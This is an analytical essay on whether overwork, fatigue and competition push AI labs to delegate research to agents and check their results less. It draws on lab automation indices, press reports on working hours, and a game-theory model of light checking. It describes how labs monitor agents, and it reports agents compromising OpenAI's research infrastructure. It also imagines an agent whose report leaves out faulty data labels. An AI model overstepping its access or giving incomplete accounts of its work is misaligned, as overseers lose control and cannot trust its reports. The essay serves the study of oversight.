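# Researcher workload and fatigue as drivers of enthusiasm for automated AI research

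## What is the claim about tired researchers and automated research?

Automated AI research is research on AI systems in which an AI model does most of the work, including choosing and running experiments. These models are usually agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early example in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the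 scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

A company has plain commercial reasons to want more of this. Agents work through the night, and a firm that does without them may fall behind rivals that use them. A less flattering explanation is that the people handing over the work are worn out, and that worn-out people like to hand things over and do not look very hard at what comes back. That explanation joins three links, and each needs its own evidence:

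1. **The workload link.** Researchers at AI labs are overworked and under competitive pressure.
2. **The delegation link.** Overwork and pressure make them keener on delegation, which means giving a task to a model instead of doing it oneself, with or without checking the result.
3. **The scrutiny link.** The same motives weaken their scrutiny, the checking that could reveal that a research result is wrong.

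Timesheets and staff surveys can test the workload link but not the delegation link, which requires checking whether the same researchers, with access to the same model, delegate more in a bad week than in a quiet one. To test the scrutiny link, an experimenter could plant errors in a model's output and count how many tired and rested people find.

Each part of the claim could be false even if the others are true. For example, tired people may delegate eagerly and check badly, but this would have little to do with AI labs if lab staff sleep well and take their holidays. Press reports of very long hours make it unlikely that staff are so well rested, though long hours alone do not show that people are overloaded. Overwork can also occur without competition, and a rested researcher may still rush because a rival is about to publish.

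The claimed link between overwork and delegation fails if overworked researchers hand over their work for reasons that would apply to anyone, such as the model being faster or a manager expecting it. Tiredness may even make researchers less likely to delegate. To delegate a vague research question, they have to write it down clearly, decide what would count as an answer, and read a long report at the end. When they are tired, it can be easier to keep working on familiar code.

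The scrutiny link fails if a lab's checks do not depend on the tired person. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. When the company ran this reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. That is useful, but the reviewer would still have missed most of those bugs, and a website bug is easier to recognise than a wrong conclusion about an experiment. Anthropic says people are still better than its models at judging which results to trust, so the scrutiny link concerns work that the company has largely kept for humans.

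Scrutiny can also decline when nobody is tired. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even a well-rested, well-meaning team can fall behind if agents produce more than it can read. Results would then go unchecked, as the claim predicts, but more rest would not fix the problem.

### Workload, fatigue and burnout

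Everyday speech runs these three words together. They name different conditions, with different causes and remedies.

Workload is how much a job demands relative to the time and attention available for it. A researcher with four training runs to watch and two reports due on Friday has a heavy workload, even if she is well rested and enjoying the work. Her workload falls if someone else takes over one of the reports.

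Fatigue is a temporary state in which work feels harder or performance falls, and rest relieves it. For example, a researcher working at one in the morning skims an error log that she would normally read line by line. After a weekend off, she reads logs carefully again, even though her task list is just as long.

Burnout is a lasting response to chronic work stress. The psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire became the standard way to measure it, described three dimensions: exhaustion, cynicism about the work, and a reduced sense of accomplishment. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses nearly the same three in its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed", classes it as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition, and restricts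 the term to working life. A burnt-out researcher, for example, comes back from two weeks' holiday still exhausted, thinks the lab's papers are pointless, and doubts that she was ever much good at writing them.

Heavy workload, fatigue and burnout lead to different predictions. A heavy workload gives researchers a reason to limit their checking, and they may do so deliberately even when alert. Fatigue should make checking worse at certain hours and better after rest. The effects of burnout are the hardest to predict, because exhaustion might make an agent's help more welcome, while cynicism might make researchers less enthusiastic about agents too. A survey that finds burnout at a lab therefore does not show that its staff are keen to automate their work.

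### Automation bias and complacency

Most of the terms for poor checking come from studies of cockpits and control rooms, where people supervise machines that are nearly always right. These terms also apply fairly well to research.

An agent might be asked to test whether a new training method makes a model better at refusing dangerous requests, using a dataset in which several hundred dangerous requests are mislabelled as harmless. The agent runs the test and writes a clear report with a refusal rate, a chart and a recommendation to adopt the method, but does not mention the faulty labels. If the researcher signs off on the report without opening the dataset, she makes an omission error, which means she misses a problem because the automated system did not report it.

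A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Suppose instead that the labels are correct, but the agent reports that several hundred are wrong and recommends deleting those examples. The researcher deletes them, although looking at ten of them would have shown her that the advice was wrong.

Both errors come from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Suppose the researcher used to open a random sample of every dataset but stopped after twenty clean reports. She has become complacent if the agent still gets one dataset in fifteen wrong, but the change is sensible if the agent has become reliable enough to justify fewer checks. A drop in checking is therefore not evidence of complacency unless the system's failure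 rate is known, and for research agents that rate is often hard to get. There are experiments on both tendencies, mostly with pilots, doctors and students.

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to establish whether an output is correct, and it varies greatly within AI research. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and anyone with the code can confirm such a figure by timing the program. Establishing that a supervision method that worked on small models will also work on large ones takes far more effort, because someone has to train the large ones. If tired people skip checks, they will presumably skip the most laborious ones first.

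Motivated reasoning is applying a lower standard of evidence to conclusions one wants to be true. A researcher whose product launch depends on a good safety score may rerun a test that the model failed but not one that it passed. She could do this without being tired or especially trusting the agent, so competition could weaken scrutiny in this way even in a lab where nobody is overworked.

### How much research do models already do?

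The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research and development (R&D) AI systems perform, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first of these measurements is called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

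The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) breaks a leading lab's work into more than sixty tasks, much as the O*NET database does for about 1,000 American occupations, and rates each task from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, in the same way as before |
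| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

In the right-hand column, a person reviews everything at level 2 and approves outputs at level 4. Approval could mean spending an afternoon rerunning the key experiment or just glancing at a chart and clicking. Both count as level 4, so a rise in the index shows that researchers have delegated more, but not how carefully they check.

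IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people at the company carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level on the scale.

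In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous. IT之家 reports that Claude's share of led work was under 1% in February, while a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, gives a starting share of 1% in March. By either account, the share grew more than twentyfold within about half a year.

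Growth of that kind is hard to explain by fatigue alone, because fatigue among Anthropic's staff can hardly have changed by a comparable amount between winter and summer. Better models are the likelier main cause of the overall increase. Anthropic dates a steep rise in code per engineer to the point in 2026 when its models began to work on their own for longer stretches. Overwork could still influence who delegates first, which tasks they delegate, and how long they spend on the report that comes back, but the index doesn't measure any of these.

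The figures are also somewhat circular, because Claude rated its own contribution. Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective", and a model that rates a closely related model's work may share its blind spots. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they can monitor such numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a related question. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR guesses that AI accounts for some 80% of the speedup. Most of the gain comes from AI that helps researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions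 on its own to the most important parts of model training. This agrees with the empty top level of the index, though readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

According to Anthropic figures reported by KSL, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. About 50 of those, the ones with the highest priority, go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so an agent reporting a wrong result from a mislabelled dataset would not trigger them. The researcher who asked for the result would still have to notice the error.

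Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it had passed 80%. In the amended version of its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase that September, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The French trade publication LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude") describes the filing's figure as a share of Claude's own code, but it covers the whole codebase. Code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

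Neither figure measures how much research Claude does. Anthropic concedes that lines of code reflect quantity more than quality, and when the multiple was 8, in the second quarter, the company called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Claude can also write nine tenths of the code while leading only a quarter of the work, because writing code is different from controlling a project. If a researcher decides on every step, tells Claude what to write and reads each result as it arrives, her project would still be at level 3, even if she typed none of the code herself.

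## How hard do researchers at AI labs work, and are they burning out?

Some researchers at the leading labs work 70 to 100 hours a week, at least for stretches, and many of them say the pace has worn them down. How common this is remains unknown, because the evidence comes almost entirely from people who agreed to talk to journalists or wrote about themselves. No lab appears to have published its staff's working hours or a burnout survey.

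### What lab staff have reported

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on Gemini, the company's main family of models, that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity (Fortune, 2025). That August, Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm at AI startups. Brin was giving advice and Orosz was writing about smaller firms, so neither figure measures how long people at the big labs worked.

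In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so a 100-hour week leaves 12 hours for meals, travel and everything else. Anyone who keeps that up is almost certainly short of sleep. But the figure seems to rest on interviews rather than time records, and comparisons with time diaries show that people who report very long weeks tend to overstate them.

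Josh Batson of Anthropic told the Journal that he and his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind saw no "natural stopping point". *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a PYMNTS summary of the Journal article, reports that many of the workers said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice. Sewak said that she had good ideas, knew that competitors faced the same time pressure, and used her free time to explore more ideas.

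If researchers choose their long hours, the case that overwork makes them want to delegate research to AI gets weaker. A researcher who works 90 hours a week because she can't bear to leave an idea untested may be as tired as one whose manager ordered it, but she has less reason to want the work taken away. She might give an agent the dull parts and keep the rest, or use agents to test even more ideas. But current employees who speak under their own names have an obvious reason to call their hours voluntary.

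The Journal's figure also describes a particular group. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) describes this kind of overwork as limited to a small set of highly sought-after experts, some of them on seven-figure pay. Labs also employ junior researchers, data specialists and the engineers who run the computing clusters, but the article gives no hours for them. There is at least one sign that managers wanted to give each person more work. In the same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a memo quoted by PYMNTS that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing". Wang also expected fewer conversations before each decision, which would offset some of the extra work.

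Nathan Lambert, who works on training the Olmo family of open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, responded to the Journal in *Burning out*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He thinks that plenty of the talk about extreme hours is showing off on social media, but that enough of it is real, and that he and his friends are affected. He is somewhat suspicious of the idea that researchers work these hours "by choice". He says the best researchers feel they will fall behind unless they run one more experiment or review one more colleague's code. A doctoral student commented on the essay on a Saturday night, after spending the day catching up on training techniques. "Nobody is forcing me", the student wrote, but the alternative seemed to be missing every interesting project in the field.

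Lambert's essay also comes closest, among these accounts, to direct testimony on the scrutiny link. He writes that as his burnout deepens, his writing gets worse, as does his ability to "spot technical dead ends." A researcher needs much the same skill when reading an agent's confident report on an experiment that was never going to work. Still, this is one man's impression of himself, and he doesn't compare it with a period when he was rested. The essay doesn't support the delegation link, because his remedies are rest and a better team culture, and he doesn't propose handing more of the job to models.

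Lambert, a former university rower, writes that training for 20 hours a week on top of a full-time degree can feel easy to someone who loves it, and that core staff at OpenAI may feel the same about their jobs. Two people who work the same 80 hours can therefore differ greatly in how tired they are, so hours alone should be treated with caution as a measure of fatigue.

The workers in the BBC's report of August 2026 sound much less willing. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) recounts that BBC journalists spoke to current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some from OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and described regular "crisis meetings" and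 harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. At the AI startup where they now work, a normal week is 50 to 60 hours, and longer before a release.

Workers at Meta told the BBC about colleagues "drafted" onto AI teams with little warning. One former employee said that people who refused had to quit. Others described late nights and feeling on call even when they were off. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the Journal's description of researchers who stay late because the science is so interesting, but the two reports may cover different people. The Journal concentrated on stars rival firms were trying to hire, while the BBC heard from people their own company had moved without asking.

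The 90-hour figure describes sprints, so it can't be used as a yearly average. Most of the people who spoke to the BBC are unnamed in TechSpot's account. Several had left their employers, and people who leave may have had the worst experiences or may just be freer to talk. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment, so the companies provided no figures that might have shown whether these accounts overstate or understate the workload.

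Amin Shali, an engineer, left Google in May 2026. He said the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, that other teams' systems then failed more often, and that engineers worked through the night to fix them. His sleep and health have improved since he left, which suggests fatigue more than burnout, though an end to night-time emergencies could relieve either. Shali's complaint is about the side effects of the AI build-up on other engineering teams, so it is weak evidence about the people who do AI research.

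In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on strain at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models independently of the companies that make them. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) described that report in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (the opening words mean "Are we making a monster?"). According to 이, several of the institute's staff had taken leave or received professional counselling for mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to the technology spreading and improving much faster than expected.

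Taking leave is more definite than feeling worn down, and an employer could easily count how many people did it, but "several" could be a small or a large share of the staff. The institute has no product to sell, so strain there can't be used to measure strain at the labs. Its staff do check the labs' models, though, and if they are exhausted, that is more relevant to how well the models are checked than to whether anyone wants to delegate work.

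### Fear of the work itself

The testers at the institute seem to have had too much testing to do and to have been alarmed by what they were testing. Someone who works ordinary hours and sleeps well may still be frightened by what their company is building, yet press reports often treat long hours, exhaustion and distress about the dangers of AI as one complaint.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), Ivan Vendrov's account of a junior job there between October 2022 and May 2023, shows how easily long hours, burnout and worry about AI can be confused. He arrived "still a little burned out" from his own startup. When he complained that he had no time for projects he believed in, his manager told him to work more hours so that he could fit them in too. He also lay awake at two in the morning because someone on Twitter had asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants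 the personality of a traumatised bureaucrat, and he feared a world full of such characters. Shorter hours would probably not have eased that worry. Vendrov warns that he wrote little down at the time and that intense moments are easier to remember. Anthropic had about forty people in its office then and has since become a very different organisation.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a clearer case of distress about the work. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In his resignation post, quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.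 He doesn't complain of long hours or tiredness in either article.

Coxon resigned because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). This means AI systems improving their own capabilities, which is where automated AI research could lead if people dropped out of it. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon proposed in an interview with WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI start by agreeing on restrictions on it. A survey that grouped Coxon with overworked colleagues under "stress" would therefore count one of the field's best-known opponents of automation as evidence that strain makes people want it.

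Coxon raised a related worry about scrutiny. He told Axios that a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners, or "skip steps in the oversight process". He was talking about the future, and added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Coxon told the BBC that his former colleagues were scared too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed part of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees are the most concerned. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in which the typical respondent gave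 a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The survey and the two researchers' statements are evidence of what people believe, and people can hold these beliefs without being distressed.

Fear doesn't always turn people against automation, either. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. Someone who shares that hope could be frightened and still want agents to do more safety research. People can even want AI development to slow down while using agents every day. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei among the signatories, and Anthropic, the company he runs, relies heavily on Claude for its own research.

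### What a burnout survey would add

Interviews can show that some researchers are exhausted, but not what share of the staff they make up. A survey could measure that share if it asked the same questions of everyone at a lab, or of a random sample, including people without complaints. It would also need questions that other researchers have already tested, so that scores are roughly comparable across workplaces.

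The best-known burnout questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. The version for general occupations has 16 statements about work, and people mark how often each applies to them, from 0 for never to 6 for every day. Five statements are about exhaustion, five are about cynicism, and six are about the sense of doing the job well. Each group gets its own score.

Looking at each score separately would help interpret the accounts above. Lambert calls his condition burnout, and he is clearly tired, but he also feels "immense responsibility" for making future Olmo models great, which doesn't sound like cynicism. He might score high on exhaustion alone, a pattern that Maslach and her colleagues call overextension and distinguish from burnout. An overextended researcher might also treat agents differently from a cynical one, because the overextended researcher still cares whether the result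 is right. Coxon's fear might not show up in the scores at all, because the inventory has no questions about whether one's work could end the world.

No published survey appears to have used the inventory on staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Its results for software engineers and university staff can show what burnout looks like in skilled desk work, but not how common it is at the labs, where the pay, the hours and the sense of historic importance are all unusual.

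A survey of lab employees might miss the most overloaded people, who may not find time to answer. An outside body would be better placed to run it, because employees facing harsh performance reviews may not trust a questionnaire from their employer. Testing the delegation link as well would require comparing each person's answers with records of how much work they handed to agents in the same weeks. Anthropic already samples its work records to measure how much Claude does, so it probably has the delegation data.

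## How does competition push labs and their staff to delegate research?

Even a well-rested researcher may delegate her experiments to agents because she fears that someone else will publish first. Competition also affects people who don't run experiments, such as the executives who decide how much research to delegate to agents.

### OpenAI's dated targets

OpenAI has set public dates for automating its own research. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the same date for the intern and March 2028 for systems that can do more advanced research. The Information, which reported his prediction, called an automated AI researcher a long-standing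 "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

By its own measurements, OpenAI met the first goal on time. Its September 6 post, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so agents could meet it and still fail often. In the six months before the post, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). They finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

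The targets don't prove that OpenAI is automating research to beat its rivals. In the September post, the company gives other reasons, including cheaper AI for everyone and help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It adds that these reasons don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki was calling for a voluntary slowdown at the same time. A company that is wary of the race but afraid of losing it might well meet its target and call for a slowdown in the same week.

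A lab has more reason to hurry if it believes that whoever automates research first will stay ahead. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a lab's research advantage may compound because the lab can use its best models before outsiders can and spend heavily on running them.

Suppose two labs are level, and one doubles its research speed six months before the other. In those six months it does a year's work at the old pace, while its rival does half a year's. If the rival then doubles its speed too, it will need three months to make up the missing work, and by then the leader will have done three more months of work. The lead therefore stays at three months. It grows only if the leader uses its new models to gain a further speedup that the rival can't match.

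Experts disagree about whether that will happen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software. OpenAI expects progress to rise more slowly than its agent statistics, because the hardest tasks to automate will become the bottleneck and computing power is limited. But executives can act on the belief that the first lab will stay ahead, whether or not it is true.

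### Ranking staff by AI use

Employees also compete with each other over who uses the most AI, according to *Nelle aziende di tecnologia si fa a gara* (Il Post, 2026; roughly, "In tech companies it's a contest"). AI models process text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and a company can count how many each person uses. Staff show off high token use to colleagues and outsiders as productive and innovative, a practice called "tokenmaxxing".

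Ranking researchers by the tokens they use directly rewards delegation, whether or not the work was worth doing. A researcher who spends an afternoon reading an agent's log uses no tokens, while a colleague who starts four more agents moves up the ranking. The colleague may hand over a task she could have done faster herself.

Il Post's article covers technology companies in general, so it is weak evidence about why researchers at the leading labs delegate. OpenAI's post orders researchers by agent use only to find the typical user, not to name them on a leaderboard. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at outside customers' prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By November, according to Udinmwen, some were spending up to $23,000 a day.

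Another explanation for heavy use is that agents help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody gains status by skipping office hours, so these researchers were probably getting answers faster from agents. A company could separate the two motives, status and usefulness, by hiding the ranking from half its teams for a month. If those teams used fewer tokens and got the same results, the ranking had been causing wasteful use.

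Managers can add to the pressure by expecting more output as agents get faster. The Meta memo's promise to make each remaining employee "more load-bearing" suggests such expectations, though the memo was about job cuts, not agents. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This is consistent with managers filling saved time with more work, but the company's computing power had also grown, and keen researchers may have run the extra experiments without being asked.

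More output leaves less time to check each result. OpenAI reports that its research organisation now gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. A researcher with that average amount who spent her whole workday reviewing it would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. If she spent two hours a day on review, she would have less than five minutes. Some agent hours need hardly any review, but a manager who asks for more experiments without allowing more time to review them is in effect asking researchers to check each one less thoroughly.

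### A game between two labs

A lab may choose light checking even if its managers know that errors are harmful. Suppose two labs use agents for the same research, and each must decide whether to check the results fully or lightly. Being first is worth 100, and a tie gives each lab 50. Light checking is faster, so a lab that checks lightly beats one that checks fully. But it also lets errors through, which reduce that lab's expected payoff by 20 and its rival's by 25. The rival might suffer, for example, because a public failure turns customers against the whole industry.

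If both labs check fully, they tie at 50 each. If only Lab A checks lightly, it wins 100 and loses 20, which leaves 80, while Lab B wins nothing and loses 25. If both check lightly, they tie again, but each loses 20 from its own errors and 25 from the other's, which leaves 5. In the table, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B checks fully | Lab B checks lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A checks fully** | 50, 50 | −25, 80 |
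| **Lab A checks lightly** | 80, −25 | 5, 5 |

Lab A and Lab B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 30 more from light checking than from full checking, whatever the other does. If Lab B checks fully, Lab A gets 80 from light checking and 50 from full checking. If Lab B checks lightly, Lab A gets 5 from light checking and −25 from full checking. Both labs therefore check lightly and get 5 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had checked fully.

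The result depends on the loss, *L*, that a lab expects from its own errors. If the rival checks fully, light checking yields 100 − *L* and full checking yields 50. If the rival checks lightly, light checking yields 50 − *L* − 25 and full checking yields −25. The advantage of light checking is 50 − *L* in both cases, so it disappears when *L* reaches 50 and reverses above that. At a loss of 60, for example, full checking is better by 10.

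The loss of 25 that each lab's errors cause its rival does not affect either lab's choice, and both would still check lightly if it were 500. With these numbers, even a law that made each lab compensate its rival in full would not change that, because a careless lab would then lose 45 in all, still less than 50. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that liability alone won't make AI safe, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because "the incentives do not line up."

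The threshold of 50 is half the prize for being first, so a lab's belief in a lasting lead strongly affects how much it checks. If a lab thinks that automating research first is worth 1,000, it will check lightly as long as its own expected loss is below 500. If it thinks rivals will catch up within weeks and that being first is worth only 30, it will check fully even if its expected loss is only 20.

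Individual researchers face a similar choice, probably with a lower *L*. The first person on a team to report a good result gets the credit, while any error in it may surface months later in someone else's project. A lab could therefore want full checking while its staff have good reasons to check lightly.

The numbers are invented, so the game can show how the incentives work but not how strong they are at any real lab. Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. In the model, the danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much each team minds if another wins. It also rises when the teams know more about one another's capabilities,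 since a team that learns of a close rival has a reason to take more risks.

Their teams differ in skill, so a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. The two labs in the simpler game are always level, so neither can do this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a situation between these two, in which American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

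### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

In the same essay, published in November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, which no lab would do if the game fully described labs' incentives. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei stresses that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

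Anthropic also restricted delegation directly. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a "first small step". Safety researchers can use the new model immediately, and everyone else can keep using the previous one.

Neither measure guarantees that anyone reads an agent's results more carefully. But both give up speed for safety, which the game predicts a lab won't do. The more speed Anthropic gave up, the more strongly the measures count against that prediction.

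Anthropic seems to have given up very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait for every new AI model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Lifland warns that the effects of waiting periods are highly uncertain.

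The delays are so short because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers keep using the best model already available, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Similarly, when new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model in August, the computing power that the analysed training runs devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in one week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

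Amodei nevertheless calls a six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose rivals are so close. He and Lifland may both be right, because Anthropic can lose customers when a model comes out six weeks late even if its research hardly slows down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could set it back more than the delay.

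Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a slowdown to 85 would have been more accurate. His judgement is about safety, but it also suggests why the episode is weak evidence against the game. In the game, a lab that checks fully while its rival doesn't loses the whole race, and Anthropic has risked far less than that.

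Anthropic may also benefit from being careful. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once a few candidates told them this. He calls this a "race to the top". If a reputation for care were worth more than 30 to each lab in the game, both would check fully. But Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore pushing others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

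OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 fits the game more easily. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks. Such an incident raises the loss a lab expects from its own carelessness, and if that loss is high enough, caution is the better choice even in a race.

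Amodei mainly proposes a law that would bind all American AI companies and require them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails. Two labs in the game would have good reason to welcome an enforceable rule, because it would raise each lab's payoff from 5 to 50.

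But an American law would leave Chinese labs free to continue. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which would use up much of that lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

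## Why would a tired or hurried person rather delegate?

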